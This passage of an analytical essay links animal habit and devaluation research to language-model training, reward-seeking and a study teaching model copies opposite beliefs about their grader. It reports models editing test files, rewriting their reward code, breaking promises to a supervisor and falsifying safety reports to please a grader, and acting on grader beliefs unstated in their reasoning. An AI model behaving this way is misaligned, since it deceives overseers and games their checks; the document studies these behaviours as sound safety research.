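where "action" is 1 if the animal performed the action and 0 if it didn't. The difference in brackets is called an action prediction error. Habit strength under this rule is a running average of how often the animal has performed the action in that situation. If the habit chose every action by itself, its strength would stay the same on average, so it couldn't discover which action pays. Some other system has to choose the rewarding action often enough for the habit to copy it.

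In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues simulated a change in rewards. Action A earned a reward half the time and action B never did, until the researchers swapped the two after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon valued B more highly, but the habit favoured A until long afterwards, and switched only once the simulated animal was regularly choosing B. The goal-directed system could drive those choices because it gained influence when rewards became scarce after the swap.

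Under both accounts of habit, a rat will keep pressing after the food is devalued away from the lever. The accounts differ once pressing delivers the devalued food, because each bad meal lowers a stored value, whereas a value-free habit weakens only when the rat does something else. The cinema-goers who kept eating stale popcorn they didn't like fit the value-free account better, although a slowly changing stored value could also persist through one box.

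Other evidence from people is mixed. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often people made a choice independently of the choice's value. More frequent choices became stronger habits, and the strength of these habits had little relation to measures of habit that depend on value. But in *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, repetition made people's responses feel more automatic without making the responses less sensitive to a change in outcomes.

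*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence for such a signal, from mice trained to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or mostly low. Dopamine in the ventral striatum followed the reward, as a reward prediction error should, while dopamine in the tail of the striatum accompanied movement. This movement signal didn't depend on the size of the reward. It shrank as the mice learned which movement went with each sound, and grew again when a familiar movement followed an unfamiliar sound.

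They then triggered dopamine release in the tail as the mice made one of the two choices. The mice made that choice more often as the session went on, but the release didn't affect the choice in progress. The mice also didn't seek out places where the release happened, so it evidently wasn't a reward in itself.

Switching off cells in the tail of the striatum made no difference early in training, but had consistent effects once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time. In a computer model of the task, the value-free part couldn't learn alone, but adding it to a value-based part made learning faster. These results suggest that mice first learn a response through reward and then store it in a form that no longer depends on reward. Greenstreet and colleagues infer from models that such a response would persist if the reward lost its value, but making the reward worthless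 would test this more directly. The region also responds to threats, so its dopamine may have more than one function.

Dopamine may signal still other kinds of error. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports that dopamine release in two other parts of the rat striatum followed errors in predicting cues that had no value. A dopamine response therefore doesn't prove that an animal is learning about reward.

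### Storing where actions lead

An animal can pass the devaluation test without planning. Carvalho and colleagues describe the successor representation, which stores how often the learner expects to reach each later situation from its present one. To find a value, the learner multiplies the expected number of visits to each situation by the reward there and adds up the results. A rat that learns this way has stored that pressing a lever leads to food. If the food becomes worthless, the value of pressing drops at once, with no search through possible actions. But if the lever starts to lead somewhere else, the rat's stored expectations stay out of date until it relearns them.

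Momennejad and colleagues used this difference in a 2017 experiment that Carvalho and colleagues review. People learned that one starting point led through a middle step to $10 and another led through a different middle step to $1. Then, without seeing the starting points again, some learned that the two rewards had been swapped, and others learned that each middle step now led to the other's end point. Either change made the second starting point the better choice. A learner with stored values would adjust to neither change, a planner would adjust to both, and a learner with a successor representation would adjust only to the swapped rewards. People adjusted to both changes but did significantly better with the swapped rewards, which suggests that they combined planning with stored predictions.

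In *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, Okitsu and Sakai (2026) argue that a single system could produce both habits and goal-directed action. Their simulated animal plans a few steps ahead and uses a stored value for everything beyond that. It learns the steps quickly and the stored value slowly, so the stored value gradually contributes more. They trained the animal for between 1 and 40 sessions, then devalued the food by changing its value from 1 to −1. The longer the training, the less the animal reduced its pressing, although the model's settings stayed the same. The shift was gradual, and devaluation still had a clear effect after 25 sessions.

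This model is simpler than Daw and colleagues' theory because it needs no rule for choosing between systems. But Daw and colleagues had already argued that blended systems can't explain why damage to one brain region prevents habits and damage to another prevents goal-directed action. Okitsu and Sakai leave the question of which brain regions do what for later.

| Account | What practice stores | The food loses its value away from the lever | Pressing then brings the spoiled food |
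|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | What each action leads to | Pressing drops at once | It stays low |
| Stored values | One number for each action | Pressing continues | It falls gradually |
| Value-free habit | How often the action followed the situation | Pressing continues | It continues until another system chooses differently |
| Successor representation | Expected later situations | Pressing drops at once | It stays low |
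| Okitsu and Sakai's single system | Individual steps and a long-term value | Pressing drops, but less after long training | It falls further |

### A default that value must overcome

Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman's theory of policy compression starts from the idea that an animal has to remember more if it responds differently in every situation than if it always does the same thing. Lai and Gershman measure how much it has to remember by the mutual information between situations and actions, which is how much the situation reveals about what the animal will do. If two lights are equally common and the animal always presses a different lever for each, the mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If it presses the same lever for both, the mutual information is zero.

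The animal then maximises its average reward minus 1/β times this burden. The best policy is

P(a | s) ∝ P(a) × e^(βQ(s, a)),

where s is the situation, Q(s, a) is the value of action a there, and P(a) is how often the animal takes the action across all situations. For a choice between pressing and not pressing, this becomes

odds of pressing = default odds × e^(β × (value of pressing − value of not pressing)).

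Suppose the default odds are 9 to 1 and not pressing is worth 0. The rat then presses with these probabilities:

| Value of the food | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| −1 | 55% | 6% |

A rat that knows the food is worthless still presses 90% of the time, because it has no reason to prefer anything else. If the food is actually unpleasant, the rat has a reason to press less, and how much less depends on β. This fits Eder and Dignath's suggestion that a mild devaluation often leaves behaviour unchanged while a strong one stops it.

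Daw and colleagues also make choice depend on e^(βQ), but they leave out P(a), so actions with equal values are equally likely. In their theory a habit persists because its value is outdated, while in policy compression the default can sustain a habit even when the value is up to date. A single test can't distinguish the two explanations, because with β = 2, an outdated value of 1.1 for pressing and 0 for not pressing also gives odds of 9 to 1.

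Theodore Moskovitz and colleagues developed related models in which the learner has a separate default policy, simpler than its main one, and is penalised when the two differ. This default can vary with the situation. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that the value-free system in mice may store such a default. This is mathematically plausible because the rule for habit strength keeps a running average of past actions, which estimates P(a).

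### The same formula in language models

The optimum for a language model trained with a KL penalty, which Brennan and colleagues wrote out for two actions, has the form

P(answer | request) ∝ reference probability × e^(reward/β).

The resemblance to policy compression arises because both objectives subtract a KL divergence from the reward. Policy compression subtracts the mutual information between situation and action, which is the average KL divergence between what the animal does in each situation and what it does overall.

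| Habit theory | Language model | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Situation, s | Request | An animal's situation includes its bodily state |
| Action, a | Complete answer | An answer contains many smaller choices |
| Overall frequency, P(a) | Reference policy | P(a) ignores the situation and follows behaviour, while the reference policy depends on the request and stays fixed |
| Value, Q | Reward | Q includes later rewards, while the reward usually scores one answer |
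| β | 1/β | In habit theory a large β favours value, while in language-model training it favours the reference policy |

A habit theorist's β of 2 thus corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.5.

The learning rules also match. Suppose each action has its own score. Supervised fine-tuning takes 1 if the example contains the action, or 0 if it doesn't, subtracts the action's current probability, and changes the score in proportion to the result. This difference is the action prediction error of a value-free habit. Policy gradient training with a running estimate of reward multiplies the same difference by a reward prediction error, which is the actual reward minus the estimate. If every answer earns exactly the estimated reward, the product is zero and repeating an answer doesn't strengthen it.

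In both the rat and the language model, correcting the evaluator does not by itself correct the stored response. The rat's evaluator is its valuation of the food, and the language model's is the reward model. Making the rat sick in another cage corresponds to retraining the reward model on new judgements. Testing the rat without food corresponds to using the language model with fixed weights. Letting the lever deliver spoiled food corresponds to training the language model further with the corrected reward.

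When judges' support for answer A over B fell from 70% to 40% in the earlier example, the calibrated gap between the scores fell from 0.85 to −0.41. If the reference policy favours A by 9 to 1 and the penalty weight is 0.5, a policy trained on the old scores picks A 98% of the time. Retraining the reward model alone does not change the policy. Training the policy again on the corrected scores, with the same reference policy, lowers the figure only to 80%, even at the optimum. If the developer uses the 98% policy as the new reference, the retrained policy picks A 96% of the time. In both cases, the policy still usually picks A even though the reward model is perfectly calibrated and most judges now prefer B.

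### Where the analogy fails

The two formulas apply at different times. An animal values the outcome when it chooses, and its formula gives the resulting choice. A language model is rewarded during training, and its formula gives the policy that training would eventually reach. Once the model is in use, the reward model usually plays no part. Best-of-n sampling is an exception, because the reward model chooses among answers the policy has written. Correcting the reward model changes those choices immediately, but it can't add answers the policy doesn't write.

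Animals and people also keep learning while they act. In the example with β = 2, a rat that finds the food unpleasant presses 55% of the time. If its default then changes to match this new behaviour, pressing falls to 14%, and it falls further as the default keeps changing. A reference policy stays as it was when the developer saved it, and a deployed model's weights normally don't change. The model's behaviour can therefore persist without any of the mechanisms that psychologists propose for habit, because nobody is training it.

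Bodily needs have no close counterpart in a language model. A meal lowers the value of food within minutes, and hunger later restores it, without the animal having to learn anything new about the lever that delivers the food. A reward model gives the same answer the same score until somebody retrains it.

People can stop and reconsider before they act, and even overtrained rats seem to keep the knowledge needed to choose differently. Language models that reason in writing before they answer can also take a change into account if the request mentions it. But the same fixed weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so earlier training also affects how the model reconsiders.

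Another difference is that an animal's default reflects what the animal itself has done, while a model's default, the reference policy, draws largely on text that people wrote. The reference policy can therefore assign high probability to an answer that the model has never given. This means that counting how often a model has given an answer doesn't measure how strongly it tends to give that answer, whereas a similar count would measure the strength of a value-free habit.

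## Whether a trained system follows a response, a goal or its grader

A rat may press a lever out of habit or because it wants the food, and outcome devaluation distinguishes the two. A language model may, as a third possibility, do whatever it expects its grader to reward, because its training text includes a good deal about how developers train and test such models. A grader is anything that scores a model's output, such as a reward model, a set of automatic checks or a monitor on a deployed system.

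### Three explanations for one behaviour

A hypothetical coding assistant earns a point whenever its program passes some tests. Throughout training, users ask for dates with the day first and the tests check for this, so the assistant learns to write dates that way. It may have learned a fixed response, putting the day first whatever anyone asks. It may have learned a goal, giving users the format they want. Or it may have learned to produce whatever the tests check for. All three earn every point in training, so the rewards can't favour one over another.

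The explanations predict different behaviour after a change, provided that nobody trains the assistant further.

| Change | Fixed response | Goal of serving the user | Belief about the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user wants the month first, and the assistant knows the tests still check for the day first | Day first | Month first | Day first |
| The assistant learns that the tests now check for the month first, but the user still wants the day first | Day first | Day first | Month first |
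| The tests change, and the assistant has no sign of it | Day first | Day first | Day first |

An experimenter can tell whether an assistant follows a response, a goal or its grader by changing the user's request and the assistant's information about the tests, one at a time. Changing the tests without the assistant's knowledge does not help distinguish these possibilities, although this is what happens when a developer corrects a reward and leaves a deployed model unchanged.

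*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking comes in degrees and varies with the situation. For example, the same model might try to satisfy users in ordinary conversation but try to satisfy its grader in coding tasks that resemble its training. The definition covers models that pursue the grader's approval as an end in itself and those that pursue it as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining.

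Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model that tells the testing software to skip every difficult test is hacking its reward, but it may only be repeating a trick that worked in training. A model that does seek reward may never cheat if it believes that graders punish cheating.

### Coins, partners and useless keys

The best-known experiments on goal misgeneralisation used small agents that had no information about graders. Langosco and colleagues' agent ran past the coin to the end of the level, so the coin was evidently not its goal. It could also dodge obstacles, so it had learned more than a fixed series of movements. But the experiment doesn't show whether the agent was heading for the end of the level or just tended strongly to move right, because both produce the same run.

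Shah and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining goals through behaviour. They consider a system's behaviour consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well, even if the system doesn't represent the goal internally. Their agent that followed a partner around the coloured spheres is more informative, because its observations included the rewards it had already received. An agent that used this information would have stopped following the bad partner after the first penalty and tried other orders. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1, while following the partner led to a large negative total. The result is therefore evidence that this agent was pursuing neither reward nor the intended goal.

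Shah and colleagues found a similar error in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, without giving it any reward training. They asked it to work out sums such as *x* + *y* − 3 by first asking the user for the unknown values, and all ten examples in its instructions had two unknowns. Gopher did well with one or three unknowns, but when a sum had none, it often asked a pointless question such as "What's 6?" before answering. They describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering, but a fixed response of opening with a question would produce the same behaviour.

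*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language model gpt-oss-20b moved through grid mazes towards a marked square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. When the experimenters removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of those runs, compared with 76% in identical mazes without a key.

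Nobody had rewarded this model for collecting keys in these mazes, so its attraction to them isn't goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense. It may come from earlier training or from the instructions, which explained what keys and doors do. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't establish a model's goal, because a model may fail through lack of ability, and a model with the wrong goal may behave well when that serves its goal. They cite a proof that an experimenter who can design new environments can identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent always acts optimally.

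They also trained simple decoders on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves mostly agreed with this map. This is evidence that the model used information about the goal's location, but it doesn't establish why it moved toward the key.

### Whether reward becomes the aim

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward shapes a policy but does not generally become its aim. In policy gradient training, the reward is a number used to change the network's weights, which strengthens whatever processing led to the rewarded action. Suppose somebody presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so the reward strengthens tendencies related to them. The robot may later work out that the button causes the reward, but this gives it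 no reason to press the button itself, because its training has never strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of reward.

Some reinforcement learning methods have been proven to find the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the learner tries every action often enough. Turner gave the example of a drug on the other side of the world. The drug might be extremely rewarding, but its reward can't strengthen anything in a person who never takes it.

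Critics have mostly accepted this description of the mechanism but disputed the conclusion. Almost any set of training situations includes some where doing the task does not earn the most reward. Suppose a grader is wrong on 5 tasks in 100. A learner that always does the task earns 95 points, while one that correctly predicts the grader earns 100. Training should therefore favour predicting the grader, if the learner understands its situation well enough to do so. Reward hacking in recent models seems to support the critics, since coding agents sometimes write the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem.

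In December 2025 Turner replied that such hacking exploits a badly specified task, while his argument concerned systems that pursue the reward signal itself. Such a system might alter the code that computes its reward, or search for whatever output its reward model scores highest. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, describe an experiment on the first of these, in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks where the models could earn the reward without doing the task. The models later rewrote a mock-up of their own reward code, but only rarely. This shows that the behaviour can occur, but its rarity fits Turner's view that it isn't the normal result of training.

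Turner also withdrew one of his original arguments. He had assumed that early in training a learner has learned nothing about reward, so it has no reward-related processing for the reward to strengthen. But a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about rewards and graders when reward training starts. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a system that mainly pursues its reward signal.

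This dispute is partly about definitions. Højmark and colleagues count a system as reward-seeking even if it pleases a grader for some further purpose. Finding such a system would not show that Turner was wrong about systems that value the reward signal itself, but it would weaken his broader advice not to assume that training makes reward matter to the trained system.

A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. Højmark and colleagues tested two versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, for reward-seeking. The versions mentioned a grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. A model can evidently act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and it can also mention a grader and then do something else.

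### Teaching two copies opposite facts

One way to test whether a model follows its grader is to tell it what the grader rewards and see what it does. In one case from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked a version of o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of text indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But such results are hard to interpret because models often recognise that they are being tested. One model reasoned that it should side with users because the graders would reward that. An experimenter who looked only at its answer would conclude that it was serving users.

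Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, instead changed what the model had learned. They wrote thousands of false documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, set in a world where graders reward a particular style of code. They then trained a copy of the model to predict this text, much as in pretraining. The documents described only what graders and others preferred, and never showed an AI system following those preferences, because the model might simply have imitated it.

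Early attempts used documents about one party's preferences at a time and failed. When a model learned that graders liked a certain style, it tended to infer that users liked it too, so adopting that style could have been a way to serve users. The final method therefore sets the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a feature *f* and users prefer its opposite. Another copy learns the reverse. The grader gap is

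grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers it and users don't − rate of *f* when users prefer it and the grader doesn't.

If the first copy uses *f* in 90% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is zero for a model influenced by neither the grader nor users, and negative for one that follows users over the grader.

For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues convert each rate to log-odds before subtracting, because a rate near 0 or 100% has little room to move. Changes from 48 to 52% and from 95 to 99% are both four percentage points, but the first is a log-odds gap of 0.16 and the second is a gap of 1.65.

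They chose three features that don't affect whether a program works: whether it builds a list in a single expression (a list comprehension) or step by step in a loop, whether it uses single or double quotation marks, and whether it handles errors or stops when one occurs. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European Union law. The law served as a control because it should matter little to a model writing code.

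To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps always favoured the party each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader and the extra training did move it towards users. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that the method measures changes between versions better than it measures any one model's absolute preference.

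### Sensitivity to the grader during training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the test to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of o3 that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering every pair of parties, every feature and both directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. Averaged over all tasks, the grader gap against each of the three other parties rose from the early checkpoint to the late one. Gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to any stated preference.

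They put the probability that the average gap had risen at 1.000 for every comparison with the grader. This figure is less conclusive than it sounds, because it accounts for the limited number of programs they sampled but not for differences between training runs, and there was only one run of o3. The gap between users and the invented law, which doesn't involve the grader, also had a 98% probability of having risen, though by much less. The trend was clear on short programming tasks but mixed on a set of real-world programming exercises. On a set that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably fell.

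The effect of reward hacking was larger. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks that rewarded any program the tests accepted, and the model had learned to alter the test files. Its average grader gap for list comprehensions on short tasks was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, had a gap of 15 points, compared with 2 for its original. Redwood had independently noticed that its version of gpt-oss-120b developed a stronger tendency to reward hack than its version of Kimi K2.5.

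The documents never mentioned test files, so a narrow trick of editing test files can't easily explain why these models adopted a grader's supposed preference for list comprehensions. The training seems to have taught the models something more general about satisfying graders.

To test a more serious choice, Højmark and colleagues wrote documents about honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool before it could get access to the tool, which it had to use to finish its task.

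| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint usually did what it had learned the grader would reward, even though in both cases OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying safety reports.

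The documents probably affected more than the model's beliefs about the grader. Both sets cut the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its original level, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made honest behaviour more likely in general. For the late checkpoint, the documents in which the grader rewarded completion left the rate close to its original level, so most of the difference between the two sets came from the documents about an honest grader.

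### Other explanations for the trend

The late checkpoint might show a larger gap because it was better at using what it had read. It mentioned the documents' claims more often in its reasoning, even when Højmark and colleagues compared reasoning of equal length. They therefore repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model had correctly recalled who preferred what. The average grader gap still rose, with a probability of at least 99.7% for each comparison. But this check used few answers from the early checkpoint, which recalled the documents correctly in at most 1.1% of its answers on ten of the fourteen sets of tasks.

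Other checks supported the original result. Every checkpoint could state what the grader preferred when Højmark and colleagues asked directly. Belief in the documents was slightly lower at later checkpoints, but it fell by similar amounts for each party. The trend remained when the researchers used plain percentages instead of log-odds, and when they included garbled answers.

More training on code may simply make graders more salient to a model, since graders may be more closely connected with programming than users, executives or lawmakers are. Højmark and colleagues suggest setting the grader against an official Python style guide, but they have not yet done so. The honesty results make this explanation less likely but do not rule it out, because those tests also involved coding.

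More recent models also show signs of grader awareness. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the instructions nor the model's reasoning mentioned a grader. Unlike the o3 experiment, this finding doesn't show how the model would behave if its beliefs about the grader changed. But the o3 experiment used short, fairly simple tasks, and checkpoints without the safety training that OpenAI gives its released models.

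### How far this resembles outcome devaluation

In both the test of opposite facts and outcome devaluation, experimenters change what the learner knows while it isn't performing the trained action, then see whether the action changes without any new reward. Language models allow a cleaner comparison than rats because the two groups can start as exact copies. With either kind of learner, behaviour may stay the same because the manipulation failed. A rat may keep pressing because it doesn't yet fully dislike the food, and a model may keep its old style because the documents haven't affected what it recalls while coding. Højmark and colleagues had to refine their documents and training extensively, and they warn that a gap of zero in a new model could mean only that the method hadn't worked.

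Devaluation, however, changes the value of an outcome. The documents leave the value of the grader's approval unchanged and change which action earns it. The equivalent for a rat would be to learn, away from the levers, that the food now comes from the other lever.

An experiment closer to devaluation would leave the grader's preferences unchanged but make its approval worthless, for example by teaching the model that nobody uses the scores any more. This could separate two kinds of reward-seeker that the grader gap does not. A model that seeks approval to avoid retraining should stop adapting to the grader once its scores can't lead to retraining, while a model that seeks approval for its own sake should continue.

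Insensitivity also means different things in the two tests. A rat that ignores a successful devaluation is acting from habit, but a model that ignores a change in the grader's preferences may either have a fixed response or be doing what users want. Comparisons without the grader help distinguish these two explanations, because a model that serves users should follow their preferences over those of an invented law, while a model with a fixed response should follow neither.

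A large grader gap is evidence against habit in the strict sense. The late o3 checkpoint usually broke its promise in one condition and rarely did in the other, so the situation alone wasn't triggering the response. The checkpoint was sensitive to consequences, like a rat that presses a lever to get the reward rather than out of habit.

### A proposed devaluation experiment

Schulz and Scheuber propose a more direct version of the animal experiment. Two identical copies of an agent built on a language model would earn rewards for responding to cues, one training briefly and the other at length. The experimenters would then make one outcome worthless, either by telling the agent or by setting that outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without saying so. Finally, they would test both copies without feedback.

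They are meant to compare weak goal-directed control and unusually strong habits, two explanations of compulsive behaviour that devaluation tests on people can't tell apart.

| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Unusually strong habit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief with long training | The agent keeps responding after both | The agent keeps responding only after long training |
| Ask which response earns which outcome | It knows little about this | It knows |
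| Switch off the link from cue to response inside the network | It keeps responding | It stops responding for the worthless outcome |

In the separate phase, the experimenters would have to present the outcome by itself and check that the agent had learned its new value. If the agent's weights stayed fixed and nothing in its context revealed that the reward was now zero, it would keep responding whether or not it had a habit. If it had to perform the old response during that phase, the experiment would measure extinction instead.

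Even a perfect match with the animal results could be misleading. A language model's training text describes how people and rats behave after long practice, so the model might keep responding because that is how such descriptions usually go. Schulz and Scheuber call this extrapolation from text. They illustrated the problem using an earlier experiment in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it was given accounts of trauma and fell after relaxation texts. They asked three models from other developers to predict how a person would score after reading the same material. All three predicted the direction and size of both changes, so the original result can't distinguish an anxiety-like state from a continuation of familiar text.

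When training has changed a model's weights, they recommend comparing the trained model with a "told copy", which is the model as it was before training, given a written description of the training history in its context. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, the description is enough to produce the result. If it doesn't, and the copy can use such a description on another task, training has added something. They reviewed 43 published studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and found that no study of a text-trained model had run this comparison or collected predictions from other models.

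Switching off part of the network would be more informative than either kind of questioning, because the agent's input would stay the same, so its text-based expectations about that input couldn't explain a change in its behaviour. But the experimenters would first have to find separate parts for habit and for goal-directed action. In a language model, the same weights may produce both, in which case the proposed test of the link from cue to response can't be run.

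The warning about text also applies to reward-seeking, since stories about AI systems that game their graders are common. Such stories alone can't explain why the late o3 checkpoint was more sensitive to graders than the early one. Both came from the same pretrained model and were given the same false documents, so reward training must have changed something. It may have taught the model to aim for reward, or strengthened a reward-seeking character the model had learned from text. Schulz and Scheuber note that rewards can bring out such characters, and suggest testing for this by removing the internal feature associated with the character.

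### Why a reward-seeker changes quickly but is hard to correct

In the honesty experiment, the late checkpoint broke its promise only 9% of the time after learning that the grader valued honesty, even though nobody had rewarded it for keeping promises or shown it examples of promise-keeping. A policy gradient learner with an entrenched response would have needed a long series of corrected rewards to change that much. A reward-seeker can apply one new fact about the grader to many situations at once, including some it has never encountered.

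This makes a reward-seeker's good behaviour fragile as well, because its conduct depends on what it has learned about its graders, whether or not that information is accurate. The documents that led the late checkpoint to keep its promises were false. A copy that read equally false documents, in which the grader rewarded completion, still broke its promise 87% of the time. If a developer corrects a grader but the model gets no sign of the change, the model will keep doing what the old grader rewarded.

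Correcting reward-seeking itself is harder. Suppose a developer adds training tasks that reward a model for keeping promises. A model with the goal of honesty keeps its promises, and so does a reward-seeker that recognises what the grader rewards. Both receive the same reward for the same action, so the policy gradient doesn't favour honesty over reward-seeking. The developer sees promise-keeping rise to nearly 100% in tests, but the reward-seeker may have learned only that this grader rewards keeping promises.

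More varied training, such as moving the coin, works well against other kinds of goal misgeneralisation because pursuing the unintended goal then loses reward. But when the unintended goal is reward itself, no choice of training tasks can make the goal differ from what training rewards. A reward-seeking system loses reward only when it is wrong about the grader, and training then tends to make its beliefs about graders more accurate.

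This argument assumes that the model predicts its grader well, but models make mistakes about whether anyone is grading them and what earns reward. It also doesn't imply that training will always favour a reward-seeker over an honest model. If the grader rewards the right behaviour everywhere, training favours neither, and earlier training may already have made honest behaviour the stronger tendency.

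Direct evidence is still scarce. As preliminary support, Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which training against covert misbehaviour carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. They also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which directly suppressing the model's internal representation of graders changed its behaviour but lowered its reward in training. A developer could apparently weaken reward-seeking this way, but if reward training then resumed, the model would have an incentive to recover the lost reward.

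## How AI systems carry a behaviour past the end of its reward

When a developer removes a faulty reward, training stops encouraging the behaviour, but the system may already have stored it in the model's weights or in text the developer will use to train the next model. It may also be in the record of earlier steps that an agent rereads as it works, or in scores that other software keeps about past results. Correcting one of these can leave the others unchanged.

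### Creature metaphors in GPT-5 models

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained in November 2025 that the newly released GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. The company checked the model's verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and of "gremlin" by 52%. GPT-5.4 brought a larger rise, which OpenAI traced mainly to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses.

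Nerdy's instructions called for playful language, which explains some of the difference. To look for a reward that had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers produced during reward training. It compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks without either word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets, whereas a reward unaffected by those words would do so in about half. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the scores were.

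OpenAI applied this reward only to answers written under the Nerdy instructions, but creature words became more common by nearly the same proportion in answers written without them. For example, if mentions tripled from 1 in 100 answers to 3 in 100 with the instructions, they would also have risen from 1 in 10,000 to about 3 in 10,000 without them. Either change adds about 1.1 to the log-odds. We would expect this if training had raised the score of creature words through weights that the model uses in all situations. However, OpenAI reports no comparison with a copy trained without the Nerdy reward, so something else may have affected both kinds of answer.

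Supervised fine-tuning gave the habit a second way to spread. OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a creature word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes still more likely to use the word.

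From the fourth step on, the habit no longer needs its reward. Fine-tuning strengthens whatever the examples contain, much as repetition strengthens a value-free habit. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further verbal tics. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

Imitation alone shouldn't make the habit more common, though. If a model writes "goblin" in 1% of its answers and then trains on a random sample of them, about 1% of the examples contain the word and the rate stays the same on average. For the rate to rise, something such as a reward or a selection step has to favour the answers that mention creatures. So the loop is a better explanation of how a new model could inherit the habit than of why the habit became more common.

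OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less. This drop doesn't show that the model had unlearned anything, because giving former Nerdy users ordinary responses would have cut mentions of goblins by about two-thirds without any change in the weights. Mentions rose again with GPT-5.5, which never shipped with the Nerdy personality. People who used it with OpenClaw, a tool for delegating tasks to agents, noticed that it kept calling software bugs gremlins and goblins, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem*.

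As a workaround, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the wording. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want these references back.

GPT-5.5 doesn't cleanly test whether the habit outlasts its reward, because it started training before OpenAI found the cause. The Nerdy reward may still have been active during part of that training, in which case the habit had not outlasted it. A clean test would remove the reward and compare two copies of the model, one fine-tuned on data that included the creature answers and one on data without them. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered its training data, but its account ends with GPT-5.5, so it doesn't show whether this worked. OpenAI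 also audited itself, and users' complaints independently confirm the habit but not its cause.

### Drift back towards pretraining

A model also keeps tendencies from before any reward training, and these can return. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that further fine-tuning tends to move a model back towards what it learned in pretraining, a property the paper calls elasticity.

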